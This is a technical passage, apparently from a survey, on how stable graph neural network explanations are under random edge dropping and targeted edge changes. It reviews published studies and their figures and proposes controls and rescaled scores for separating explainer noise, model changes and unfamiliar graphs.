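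The usual test drops each edge independently, so many draws remove more than two edges. At $p = 0.1$, a draw removes both decisive edges with probability 0.01, and at least one of 100 draws will do so 63 per cent of the time. But one such draw barely changes the average. If the similarity is 0.95 on 99 draws and 0 on the other, the mean is 0.94. Reporting the lowest score next to the mean requires no extra draws and would reveal the bad one.

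### What two changed edges can do

Li and colleagues looked for decisive changes in practice. They trained GCNs on six datasets and explained the predictions with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, which learns edge scores by adding noise to edges that the prediction doesn't need. They could add or delete at most two edges per graph, or ten on OGBN-Products, a large network of products that Amazon customers bought together. Every edge in the original explanation had to stay in the graph, the prediction had to stay correct, and the distribution of node degrees had to stay nearly the same.

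The table shows the percentage of original explanatory edges missing from the new explanation. "Targeted" means the more damaging of the study's two kinds of deliberate change, and "random" means the same number of random changes made under the same rules.

| Explainer | MUTAG: random | MUTAG: targeted | OGBN-Products: random | OGBN-Products: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35 | 65 | 21 | 42 |
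| PGExplainer | 45 | 65 | 8 | 36 |
| GSAT | 26 | 70 | 12 | 32 |

On Reddit-Binary, a set of graphs of online discussions, the figures for GSAT were 27 and 57 per cent. Random changes thus altered the explanations much less than targeted ones did, especially for PGExplainer on OGBN-Products. But on MUTAG, two random changes still replaced between a quarter and nearly half of the explanation, so a random test would have revealed a problem. The random figures are also averages, and the worst of many random changes might come much closer to the targeted result.

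Some of the change could in principle be GNNExplainer's ordinary variation between runs, although Li and colleagues list its starting mask as deterministic, which would remove the usual source of that variation. Better evidence comes from a gradient-based method, which does not vary between runs. The researchers gave it graphs they had altered to mislead other explainers. On MUTAG, 54 per cent of its explanatory edges changed, compared with 18 per cent when the alterations were random.

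The original explanatory edges stayed in place, so losing them can't account for these results. Some of the new explanations may still be correct, as in the two-motif case, because an added edge can connect a node to new evidence.

An explainer's own scores are a poor guide to which edges are decisive. On MUTAG, deleting the two highest-scored edges outside GSAT's explanation changed 27 per cent of the explanation, about as much as random changes.

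### Accuracy on graphs with known explanations

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* measured the accuracy of explanations by their Jaccard index with the true ones. It used a two-layer GCN to classify nodes in seven synthetic ShapeGGen datasets, which had 59 to 1,018 nodes. Changes chosen to mislead PGExplainer altered 3.3 to 7.0 edges on average and lowered the index by 0.09 to 0.27, from starting values of 0.31 to 0.68. At most 0.2 per cent of the predicted labels changed, although the predicted probabilities moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average.

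The paper compares the targeted change with two kinds of random change, neither of the same size. Flipping 15 random node pairs (adding an edge where there was none and deleting it where there was one) lowered accuracy by at most 0.04. Most such flips are too far from the node under explanation to affect a two-layer GCN's prediction for it. Rewiring 16 edges near the node lowered accuracy by 0.29 to 0.60, but it also changed 16 to 27 per cent of the labels. That many rewirings can easily break up the motif. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse a targeted change is than a random one of the same size in the same place.

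The accuracy figures have another problem. The paper also tested other explainers on the altered graphs, including one that assigns random scores. These are the results of a single run on the dataset with the largest losses:

| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% |
| GradCAM | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% |
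| GNN-LRP | 0.713 | 0.394 | 45% |
| Random scores | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% |

Added edges can't distort random scores, yet the accuracy of those scores fell by the same proportion. This is probably because the measure counts the top quarter of edges as the explanation. Added edges bring more of the graph within the node's reach, so the top quarter grows while the true explanation stays the same size. On the other five datasets in this comparison, random scores lost 21 to 35 per cent of their accuracy and PGExplainer lost 30 to 37 per cent. Much of the apparent damage may therefore come from the measure. The study by Li and colleagues compares lists of fixed length, so it is better evidence of fragility.

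The results also add to the doubts about cosine similarity. On the smallest dataset, targeted changes lowered accuracy by 0.18 but left the cosine at 0.92, while random flips lowered accuracy by only 0.04 but reduced the cosine to 0.80. Judged by cosine alone, the random flips would seem more harmful.

### Explainers built for robustness

In *V-InFoR* (2023), which predates both studies, Wang, Yin and colleagues tested six explainers on altered graphs from BA-3Motifs, a synthetic dataset. Their score combines how often the explanation alone gives the original class with how often deleting the explanation changes the class. Randomly flipping 20 per cent of edges without changing the label lowered the average score by 31 per cent. Targeted changes to at most 10 per cent of edges, which did change the label, lowered it by 41 per cent.

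The proposed explainer, V-InFoR, learns what the graphs in a dataset have in common and draws its node vectors from that shared distribution, so it depends less on the details of one damaged graph. With 20 per cent random flips, it scored 9 per cent higher than the best of the six on BA-3Motifs and 29 per cent higher on Mutag. The Mutag score rose only from 0.22 to 0.29, and deleting V-InFoR's explanation changed the predicted class of only 17 per cent of the molecules. With targeted changes to at most 10 per cent of edges, the gains were 14 per cent on BA-3Motifs and 11 per cent on Mutag. These measured results do not guarantee similar gains under other changes.

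In *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use two geometric properties of edges. An edge's curvature reflects how closely the neighbourhoods of its two ends are connected, and its resistance is the electrical resistance there would be between those ends if every edge in the graph were a resistor. They prove that these properties can bound the robustness of an explanation, and build them into existing explainers. Across nine datasets, the modified explainers were more robust than the six originals, by up to 10 per cent in relative terms, and fidelity improved in 80 per cent of cases. This gain is useful, but if changing two edges can overturn an explainer's output, an improvement of this size would leave it almost as fragile as before.

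*Towards Robust Heterogeneous Graph Explanations under Structural Perturbations* (Lu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoHeX, which extends the approach of V-InFoR to graphs with several types of nodes, such as authors, papers and journals, and several types of edges. The paper analyses how different GNNs for such graphs amplify structural noise through message passing. RoHeX filters this noise before generating the explanation. The paper reports better fidelity and robustness than existing explainers on several real datasets. This result, too, is experimental and does not guarantee robustness in the worst case.

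### A certified number of edges

The researchers behind the 2024 fragility study later developed an explainer with such a guarantee. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, call it XGNNCert. For a given graph, it certifies a number $M$ such that no change of up to $M$ edges can alter the prediction or leave fewer than $\lambda$ of the original $k$ explanatory edges in the new explanation. It works by voting:

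1. A fixed rule assigns every possible edge, present or absent, to one of $T$ groups. The default is 70.
2. For each group, XGNNCert builds a version of the graph. It contains the group's real edges, plus every possible edge from a number of other groups equal to 30 per cent of $T$, whether or not those edges exist.
3. The GNN classifies each version, and the versions vote on the class.
4. The explainer scores the edges of each version that chose the winning class, and these versions vote on the explanatory edges.

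The filler edges in step 2 depend only on the list of nodes, so changing one real edge alters only one version. That can move the version's vote from the leader to a rival, so each changed edge narrows a lead by at most two votes.

Suppose the winning class leads by 50 votes to 20. The lead survives any 14 changes. Suppose also that the explanation has five edges and at least two must remain. This can fail only if four competitors overtake the second-ranked original edge. If that edge has 40 votes and the fourth-ranked competitor has 27, the lead of 13 survives six changes, so the certified number is six. (The competitors include absent edges that an attacker could add.)

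On SG+House, a synthetic dataset with house motifs, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five true explanatory edges would stay in its explanation under arbitrary changes to an average of 6.2 edges. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it allows three of the five to be wrong. In tests on five datasets with two targeted changes per graph, 0 to 7.4 per cent of XGNNCert's explanatory edges changed, compared with 48 to 84 per cent of V-InFoR's. XGNNCert's figures may be low partly because the changes were not well suited to attacking an explainer that uses voting. As Li and colleagues themselves argue, stronger attacks often break defences supported only by experiments.

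The guarantee requires XGNNCert to run the explainer 70 times per graph, although the runs can take place in parallel. With PGExplainer as the base, its accuracy on undamaged graphs was almost unchanged on SG+House but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 on Benzene. The certificate also applies to the voting system, not to a single GNN already in use. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds, each version would contain about 130 filler edges and, on average, less than one real edge from its own group. An explanation built from such versions may be stable partly because each version depends so little on the actual molecule. Liu and colleagues raise the related objection that an ensemble's explanations from different inputs can contradict one another.

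The certificate also doesn't cover ordinary edge loss. It has to assume that nobody deletes the explanatory edges, because six deletions could otherwise remove all five. Random dropping can delete any edge, including these, and at $p = 0.1$ it removes at least one of the five in 41 per cent of draws.

### Accidental loss and what a random test supports

The main reply to the worst-case view is that nobody selects missing data to mislead an explainer. A laboratory may fail to detect a protein interaction, for example. If only one pair in 435 is decisive and pairs go missing by chance, the risk to any one explanation is about 0.2 per cent. That figure is more useful to someone worried about incomplete records than knowing that a decisive pair exists. The worst case is the right concern where someone could benefit from altering the explanation, as in fraud detection or content moderation.

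A random test measures how much explanations change under typical edge loss. For example, it might show that explanations keep an average Jaccard index of 0.80 when each edge has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.84. This result applies to the trained model tested, to graphs like those in the sample, and to that pattern of loss.

Random testing can also put an upper bound on how common bad cases are. If 100 random pair removals on one graph all leave the explanation intact, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that removing a pair would change the explanation for fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. In the 30-edge graph, there could still be 12 such pairs. Bounding the worst case requires either checking every change or proving something about how the explainer works.

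Random draws can contribute to such a proof if they are part of the method. In randomised smoothing, a model's output is the majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, and a small change to the input can shift that vote by only a limited amount. Li and colleagues cite such certificates for GNN classifiers and for explanations of image models. These certificates hold with high probability, not with certainty, and they apply to the smoothed method, not the original.

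### When edge loss is uneven

The reply that edges can be lost by accident also has a weakness, because accidental losses need not be uniform. Wang and colleagues model natural noise as affecting every part of a graph "without any distinction", and dropping each edge with the same probability rests on the same assumption. Real gaps often follow a pattern. For example, recorded interactions are scarce around little-studied proteins, and a social-media user who hides their contacts removes many edges at once.

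Suppose a 30-edge protein network has 24 edges between well-studied proteins, each with a 5 per cent chance of being missed, and six edges around a neglected protein, each with a 30 per cent chance. The average is 10 per cent, so a uniform test would use $p = 0.1$ and remove any given pair with probability 0.01. If both decisive edges belong to the neglected protein, the true probability of missing both is 0.09, nine times as high. If both are between well-studied proteins, it is 0.0025, a quarter of the uniform figure. The uniform test would therefore understate the risk in the first case and overstate it in the second, even though its average rate of loss is correct.

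Edges can also be missed together. If two edges each have a 10 per cent chance of being missed, but are always missed together because the same experiment would have detected both, then both are missing in 10 per cent of cases, instead of the 1 per cent expected if they were missed independently.

Such patterns are easy to build into the test, either by giving each edge its own dropping probability or by dropping all the edges of a randomly chosen node together. Choosing the right probabilities is harder. If a database has kept its older versions, the edges added since then indicate which kinds of interaction it used to miss. Researchers can use those additions to set the probabilities, or they can run the explainer on the old and new versions and compare the results.

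## Why an explanation changes when edges are dropped

However a test drops edges, a low score shows only that the explanation changed. Supporters of the test tend to blame the explainer, while critics reply that a correct explanation sometimes has to change. Either side can be right, because a change has three possible causes. The explainer may return different scores each time it runs. The GNN may compute its prediction differently once edges are missing. Or the reduced graph may be so unlike the training data that the model's output on it means little. Only the first cause is clearly a flaw in the explainer, and all three can occur in the same random draw of dropped edges.

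### Randomness in the explainer

Randomness is the easiest cause to detect, because it changes the explanation even when no edges are dropped. The Stability score of Nerini and colleagues is the repeat-run similarity, $1 - \lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert_2 / 2$ for scores scaled to length 1, averaged over pairs of runs on the same input. They run at least 30 pairs and stop once the average is precise enough, which took 35 to 40 pairs on average. Comparing every pair within a small set of explanations takes fewer runs. Nine runs give 36 pairs, which would take 72 runs if each pair were run separately.

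Only GNNExplainer and GraphMask fell short of a perfect 1. Nerini and colleagues rate anything from 0.95 up as suitable for reports to regulators, although they also warn that GNNExplainer's 0.96 to 0.97 may cause problems there. The warning deserves more weight than the rating, because the scale is generous. For a single pair, it relates to cosine similarity by

$$\cos = 1 - 2\,(1 - \text{Stability})^2,$$

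so 0.96 corresponds to a cosine of 0.997, and GraphMask's lowest average, 0.80, to a cosine of 0.92. The guidelines describe 0 as "completely random explanations", but two masks of random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65.

An explainer can have a Stability of 0.96 even if it ranks edges at random. This happens, for example, if it gives every edge a score of 0.5 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.028. Something similar may be why GNNExplainer does so well here, even though its top-ten lists in *GNNX-BENCH* shared only six or seven edges between runs.

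*Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Llorente, Boal and colleagues, 2026), a study of computing speed, provides further evidence, apparently by accident. Its method divides a graph into clusters and explains one node from each cluster at the same time. The division cuts edges at the cluster borders, so the method copies back the missing neighbours, either all of them or a random share. Restoring all of them gives each node the same surroundings as in the full graph, so a deterministic explainer must return the same scores.

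An explanation counts as "affected" if, after its node scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1, at least one node's score changes by more than a threshold. The table gives the percentage of affected explanations for a GCN on Cora with 16 clusters. Leaving out all the border edges removed 14 per cent of the graph's edges.

| Explainer | Threshold | All border edges restored | No border edges restored |
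|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.2 | 83.1 | 92.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.5 | 49.4 | 60.9 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.7 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| Plain gradient | 0.2 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

When no edges were dropped, the plain gradient and two other gradient methods gave the same explanations as before, but by the loosest standard, 83 per cent of GNNExplainer's explanations changed.

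Although 83 per cent of explanations were affected, only 12 per cent of individual node scores moved by more than 0.2. The first figure is much higher because an explanation counts as affected if even one of its nodes moves that much. If each node independently had a 12 per cent chance of doing so, 84 per cent of 14-node explanations would be affected.

Llorente and colleagues claim that their method gives exactly the same explanations as running the explainer one node at a time, but their figures for GNNExplainer contradict this. The likely reason is that GNNExplainer starts from random masks. Fitting masks for 16 nodes at once could also alter the result. Comparing two ordinary runs would settle which is responsible, but the study does not do this. Batching probably plays a small part, since going from 16 clusters to 128 raised the figure only from 83.1 to 85.7 per cent.

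### Subtracting the noise floor

Correcting the result with edges missing by subtracting the result at zero edge loss can mislead when the results are percentages like these. At a threshold of 0.2, losing the border edges adds 9 points for GNNExplainer and 31 for the plain gradient, so GNNExplainer looks more robust. At 0.7, it adds 39 points for GNNExplainer and 1.5 for the plain gradient, and the order reverses. The comparison at 0.2 favours GNNExplainer because 83 per cent of its explanations already counted as affected at zero edge loss, so its figure could rise by at most 17 points.

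Squared distances avoid this problem because independent sources of variation add up. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two runs on the original graph and $s'_1$ and $s'_2$ two runs on the reduced graph, all restricted to the surviving edges and scaled to length 1. Let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the averages that many runs on each graph would approach. If the runs use independent random numbers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s_1 - s'_1 \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2 + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\lVert s_1 - s_2 \rVert^2 + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\lVert s'_1 - s'_2 \rVert^2 .$$

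The last two terms are the noise floor. Suppose two runs on the original graph differ by 0.04 on average, two runs on the reduced graph differ by 0.06, and a run on the original graph differs from a run on the reduced graph by 0.09. The noise floor is the average of the first two numbers, 0.05, so more than half of the 0.09 change is noise and the remaining 0.04 is the effect of the missing edges.

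The calculation needs a second run on both the original graph and the reduced one, because an explainer can become noisier as edges are removed. The estimate from a single draw can be negative, so one should average over draws before interpreting the result. Top-$k$ overlap has no such formula, so the best option is to report the overlap at $p = 0$ next to the overlap at the chosen $p$. An overlap of 0.45 after dropping edges is poor if repeated runs on the original graph agree perfectly, but unremarkable if their overlap is only 0.5.

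Averaging the scores of several runs before comparing them also reduces the noise. Ten runs per graph cut the noise floor to a tenth but take ten times as much computation. The result then describes the averaged explainer, so the test is fair only if users will also receive averaged explanations.

Fixing the random seed may not keep each edge's starting value the same when edges are dropped. GNNExplainer draws one starting value per edge, so if the third edge is missing, the fourth may receive the third's old value, and so on for every later edge. Storing a starting value for each edge prevents this, but a fixed seed still only hides the noise, since a user with another seed would get a different explanation.

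### A change in the model's computation

Once the noise is removed, any remaining change in the explanation is caused by the missing edges. Whether that change is a fault depends on how the GNN processed the reduced graph. An unchanged label is only weak evidence that the GNN processed it the same way as the full graph, as in the example of the molecule with two sufficient motifs.

For explainers whose scores add up to the model's output, an unchanged output can even guarantee that scores change. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have this property, measured relative to the output with every edge shut. As long as that baseline output is the same for both graphs, dropping a set of edges $D$ implies

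$$\sum_{e\ \text{kept}} (s'_e - s_e) = f(G') - f(G) + \sum_{e \in D} s_e .$$

If an explainer's relevance scores sum to the output, the scores of the surviving edges must change when a draw removes a relevant edge but leaves the output unchanged. For example, if the dropped edges carried a relevance of 0.2 and the output stays at exactly 1, the surviving edges must gain 0.2 in total. If their scores all grow in proportion, cosine similarity is unaffected. With redundant evidence, however, the gain goes to the edges that now support the prediction alone.

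A stricter test can exclude many of these draws. GraphXAI, the software library from Agarwal and colleagues, requires the altered graph to have the same predicted label and also limits how far the model's behaviour may move:

$$\lVert \mathcal{L}(G) - \mathcal{L}(G') \rVert_p \le \delta .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ can be the model's raw outputs or its embeddings, which are the vectors it computes for nodes or graphs before classifying them. The constant $\delta$ is very small. Instability is the largest cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the original explanation and the explanation of any altered graph that meets both conditions.

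Dropping edges can change a graph's embedding without changing the model's output. Suppose one unit in the model is 1 when motif A is complete, another is 1 when motif B is complete, and the output is the larger of the two. If a draw breaks A, the embedding changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1) but the output stays at 1. A limit on the change in output keeps this draw, while a limit of 0.1 on the change in embedding discards it. Embeddings also contain information that the classifier ignores, so the embedding limit will discard some harmless draws too. A report should include the share of draws that were kept.

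Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to a synthetic graph with over 10,000 nodes and planted house motifs. Each explanation selects the top quarter of nodes. Accuracy is the overlap with the planted explanation. In the other two columns, lower values are better.

| Method | Instability | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| GradCAM | 0.263 | 0.222 | 0.452 |
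| GNNExplainer | 0.431 | 0.102 | 0.534 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.727 | 0.142 | 0.545 |
| SubgraphX | 0.745 | 0.324 | 0.254 |
| Plain gradient | 0.806 | 0.193 | 0.392 |
| Random selection | 0.920 | 0.148 | 0.579 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.984 | 0.133 | 0.541 |

PGExplainer was the most stable method but about as unfaithful as random selection. SubgraphX was the most accurate and most faithful by a wide margin, but it was among the less stable methods. If the model's behaviour really stayed the same in these comparisons, SubgraphX's instability is hard to attribute to a change in the model's reasoning.

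The figures do not isolate the effect of dropping edges, because the altered graphs also include changes to node features. The filter may also account for part of PGExplainer's lead. It keeps only graphs with similar embeddings, and PGExplainer computes its scores from the GNN's node vectors, so the filter tends to keep PGExplainer's inputs similar too.

The use of a maximum matters most. Two random selections of a quarter of the nodes have an average cosine distance of 0.75, but the random baseline scored 0.920, presumably because the measure records the largest of several distances. An explainer with some randomness gets a higher score for the same reason, even if dropping edges has no effect on it. SubgraphX searches for its explanation by random sampling and PGM-Explainer perturbs features at random, so this may raise both of their scores. A fair noise floor is the largest distance among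 an equal number of repeated runs on the unchanged graph. The maximum can also miss the true worst case, because it covers only the sampled graphs.

Instead of discarding draws, one can record how far the output and embedding moved in each draw and plot the change in the explanation against those movements. If the explanation changes a lot while the output and embedding barely move, that is evidence against the explainer. This can happen with gradient methods when a ReLU unit near zero switches on or off, which changes the gradient sharply but hardly moves the output.

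### Graphs unlike the training data

Random dropping can also produce graphs that the model never learned to handle. Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds, 18 of them outside any ring. Removing any of those 18 splits the molecule, and at $p = 0.1$ at least one of them is dropped in 85 per cent of draws ($1 - 0.9^{18}$). The atoms next to a missing bond keep their original features, such as the number of attached hydrogens, so the features no longer match the structure. The model still returns a prediction for the fragments. An explanation of that prediction may be correct, but we learn little from it about how the model treats real molecules.

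*GInX-Eval* reports that when a GNN received only the explanatory fragments of a toxic MUTAG molecule, the embeddings lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. This is an extreme case of the problem, because the fragments were much smaller than the graphs that mild edge dropping produces.

The study's main experiment offers a way to measure the effect. For each level of edge removal, the researchers fine-tuned the GNN on training graphs with edges missing, then compared its accuracy with the original model's on test graphs reduced in the same way. In one condition, they removed the edges outside the known explanation first. These edges should contain no information about the label. On both MUTAG and a synthetic dataset with houses and grids, the original model still lost accuracy, while the fine-tuned one did not. The most likely reason is that the graphs were unfamiliar to the original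 model, although it may also have relied on some of the supposedly irrelevant edges.

On real datasets, the fine-tuned models kept most of their accuracy even after heavy removal:

- With half of the edges in MUTAG molecules randomly modified, accuracy was still 85 per cent.
- Across four real datasets, the largest increase in the error rate was about 30 percentage points, on Benzene.
- On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits, the increase was only around one percentage point. The researchers suggest that node and edge features matter more than structure there.

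These figures suggest that the remaining edges and features often contain enough information for the prediction. They don't show that an ordinary GNN copes well with missing edges, because the models had received extra training on such graphs. The researchers suspect that many of MUTAG's edges are redundant or correlated. This supports critics of the edge-dropping test, since a model with redundant evidence can reasonably rely on different edges after some are dropped.

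It is harder to say how much of a fall in accuracy comes from unfamiliar graphs. Removing 90 per cent of edges from MUTAG, starting with those in the known explanation, lowered accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. The difference of 0.07 would be the part due to unfamiliarity. But elsewhere the paper gives 28 per cent for what appears to be the same fall with fine-tuning, and then none of the fall without fine-tuning would be due to unfamiliarity.

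Many explainers run the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on, even before a test drops any edges. GNNExplainer runs the GNN on graphs with weakened edges while it fits its mask, and Integrated Gradients evaluates the model with every edge gate partly closed. If the model is erratic on such inputs, the explanation of the full graph may already be poor, and dropping edges adds to the problem.

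*RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) addresses this for knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as who founded which company. A GNN predicts missing facts, and the explainer looks for a small set of known facts that supports each prediction. That set can be thousands of times smaller than the full graph, so the GNN may make poor predictions from it. Earlier researchers dealt with this problem by training a second GNN, called an evaluator, on graphs from which they dropped edges with a uniform probability. The explainer then tests its masks on the evaluator instead of the original GNN.

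Kubo and colleagues argue that uniform dropping does not suit knowledge graphs because the relevant facts usually lie close to the entity in question. They therefore raise the dropping probability with distance from that entity, up to a maximum. They also freeze the evaluator while the explainer trains, because otherwise the evaluator could learn to use edges that the mask had marked as unimportant.

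An evaluator has different weights from the original GNN, so an explanation that works for the evaluator may not describe the original. Kubo and colleagues partly check this by feeding the finished explanations back to the original GNN. However, they look for facts that support the true answer, whether or not the original GNN predicted it. This is reasonable for finding evidence, but it gives weaker support to claims about how the original GNN makes its predictions.

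### Does training with DropEdge help?

An evaluator drops edges to support the explainer. DropEdge applies the same idea to the model by removing random edges during training. This should make thinned graphs more like those the model was trained on, and the fine-tuning results in *GInX-Eval* suggest that such training can preserve accuracy, but it does not necessarily make explanations more stable.

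Redundant evidence could make explanations less stable when a model is trained with DropEdge. Suppose every toxic training molecule contains motifs A and B. A model trained on intact molecules could rely on A alone and still classify all of them correctly. With DropEdge at a rate of 0.1 and three bonds per motif, A is broken but B intact in about 20 per cent of the toxic training examples, so learning B as well helps the model classify them. Its predictions should then survive the loss of A more often, but when they do, the correct explanation will move from A to B, which cannot happen in a model that ignores B.

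The share of edges dropped during training can also affect explanations. If DropEdge removes half of the edges, a node with ten neighbours receives five messages on average during training. On the full graph it receives ten, so under GIN's sum rule the total is larger unless the software rescales the messages. Heavy DropEdge can therefore make the full graph less similar to the training inputs than a thinned graph is. Under the mean rule, the typical size of the aggregated vector changes much less. It is sensible to compare the model's accuracy on full and thinned graphs before running any explainer.

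DropEdge does not change GNNExplainer's random starting masks. Training with DropEdge also produces a different model, so good stability afterward is no evidence about the explanations of a model already in use.

### Controls for each cause

A few controls can separate these causes. Suppose the average squared distance between explanations at $p = 0.1$ is 0.20, and repeated runs put the noise floor at 0.05. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.15. Suppose this remainder averages 0.02 in the 35 per cent of draws where the model's embedding hardly moved and 0.22 in the other 65 per cent. Nearly all of the change in the explanations then accompanies a change in the model, so this evidence does not show that the explainer is unstable. If the remainder were 0.15 in both groups, the explainer would be the more likely cause.

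Such a pattern doesn't prove that the new explanations are correct, because an explainer can respond incorrectly to a real change. Checking their correctness requires a faithfulness test on the reduced graph, such as SimOAR.

The random and fixed-rule explainers in the table show what scores the test would give to explanations that contain no information about the model, such as those from the atomic-number rule. They do not isolate any of the three causes.

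| Control | What it isolates | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs at $p = 0$ | The explainer's randomness | Any difference is noise. Repeat the runs on reduced graphs too, and subtract the noise floor on a squared-distance scale. |
| A random explainer | The chance level of the similarity measure | An explainer that scores no better carries nothing over from one graph to the other. |
| A fixed-rule explainer | The effect of the scoring method and the lost edges | If it scores below 1, the shortfall comes from how the test treats missing edges. If it scores 1, a perfect score is no evidence of faithfulness. |
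| A model retrained on graphs thinned at the same $p$ | Unfamiliar graphs | If explanations change much less than for the original model, unfamiliarity is a likely cause. Use several training runs, because a retrained model may rely on different edges. |
| Change in output and embedding, reported beside the change in explanation | A change in the model's computation | A large change in the explanation with almost none in the model counts against the explainer, after subtracting noise. |

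## How the dropping probability shapes the result

The controls above all take the dropping probability $p$ as given. But $p$ sets how much of the graph each draw removes, so it partly determines the score regardless of the explainer. For the usual top-$k$ Jaccard index, an average of 0.60 is middling at $p = 0.1$, close to the maximum at $p = 0.2$, and impossible at $p = 0.5$.

### What each draw removes

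In a graph with $m$ edges, the number of lost edges follows a binomial distribution with mean $pm$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$. A draw removes nothing with probability $(1-p)^m$. A motif of six edges stays whole with probability $(1-p)^6$, and a path of $L$ steps with probability $(1-p)^L$. For a molecule with 30 bonds:

| $p$ | Average number of lost edges | Draws that remove nothing | Six-edge motif stays whole | Three-step path stays whole |
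|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% | 74% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4% | 53% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.1% | 26% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 15 | almost none | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Draws that remove nothing can hide a poor result. A deterministic explainer scores 1 on each of them, so if its average on the damaged graphs is $S_d$, the reported average is

$$S = (1-p)^m + \left[1 - (1-p)^m\right] S_d .$$

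With $S_d = 0.6$ and 30 edges, the reported score is 0.90 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.69 at $p = 0.05$. The explainer performs equally badly on damaged graphs in both cases. The score is higher at $p = 0.01$ because 74 per cent of the draws drop no edges.

Node classifiers often work on much larger neighbourhoods. In one with 3,000 edges, $p = 0.01$ removes about 30 edges, usually between 19 and 41, and almost never removes none. Yet any particular six-edge motif still has a 94 per cent chance of staying whole, the same as in the molecule. The dropping probability therefore indicates how likely a small piece of the graph is to be damaged, but the damage to the whole graph depends on the number of edges lost.

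Dropping edges affects nodes with few edges most, because a node with $d$ edges loses all of them with probability $p^d$. At $p = 0.1$, that is 10 per cent for a node with one edge and 0.1 per cent for a node with three. If the node being explained has a single edge, a tenth of the draws leave the explainer with nothing to score.

### The range of possible scores

Suppose an ideal explainer ranks the surviving edges exactly as it did before. If a draw removes $J$ of the original top $k$ edges, the new list keeps the other $k - J$ and fills the gaps with the next $J$ edges in the ranking. The two lists then share $k - J$ edges and contain $k + J$ distinct ones. Since $J$ averages $pk$, the ceiling on the Jaccard index is about

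$$\frac{k - pk}{k + pk} = \frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which is 0.82 at $p = 0.1$, 0.67 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.33 at $p = 0.5$. (The exact average is slightly higher, because draws that remove fewer edges than average raise the index more than the others lower it. For $k = 10$ and $p = 0.1$ it is 0.83.)

The chance level comes from an explainer that fills its new list at random. There are about $(1-p)m$ surviving edges, so each has a probability of $k/((1-p)m)$ of getting onto the list. About $(1-p)k$ of the original top edges survive. Multiplying the two gives an average overlap of $k^2/m$, from which $p$ has cancelled out, and an index of about

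$$\frac{k^2/m}{2k - k^2/m} = \frac{k}{2m - k}.$$

For lists of ten edges in a 30-edge graph, this is 0.2 at every dropping probability. The ceiling falls towards it as $p$ grows. A score is easier to interpret as a position between the two:

$$S^* = \frac{S - S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{chance}}} .$$

Suppose an explainer scores 0.60 at $p = 0.1$, 0.52 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.28 at $p = 0.5$. These raw scores fall steeply, but the rescaled scores are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.60, so most of the decline comes from the falling ceiling. Rescaling also magnifies errors. At $p = 0.5$ the range from chance to ceiling is only 0.13 wide, so an uncertainty of ±0.04 in the raw score becomes ±0.30 in the rescaled score.

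Removing the dropped edges from the original ranking before picking its top $k$ makes the maximum score 1, but the chance level then rises with $p$ because both lists are drawn from fewer remaining edges. The chance level becomes $k / (2(1-p)m - k)$, which in the same example is 0.23 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, so even with this better method a raw score of 0.5 can be no better than chance.

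Chance levels also matter when no edges are missing from the graph. In the repeated GNNExplainer runs of *GNNX-BENCH*, the Jaccard index was 0.80 on AIDS, a set of small molecules, but only 0.18 or 0.19 on IMDB-B. An average AIDS molecule has 16 edges, so two random lists of ten edges would score about 0.45. An average IMDB-B graph has 97 edges, so chance is about 0.05. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the two results are roughly 0.64 and 0.13. GNNExplainer is still more repeatable on AIDS, but part of its 0.80 comes from the small size of the graphs, and a graph with exactly ten edges always scores 1.

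### Noise levels in published tests

Published tests use very different amounts of noise, and most do more than drop edges. In *D4Explainer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactual explanations, which propose changes to the graph that would alter the prediction. They added or removed edges at random with a probability below 0.1, because more noise might change the predicted label. Their score is the share of the $K$ most relevant edges in the original explanation that reappear in the explanation of the noisy graph. Each explanation could modify 20 per cent of the graph's edges.

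On BBBP, a dataset about which molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, Chen and colleagues' own explainer scored highest at every noise level. It was about level with PGExplainer on Mutag and with Integrated Gradients on NCI1. Once the noise exceeded 5 per cent, only 65 per cent of the noisy NCI1 graphs kept their original label, far fewer than on the other two datasets. They attribute the fall in robustness beyond that point to this sensitivity.

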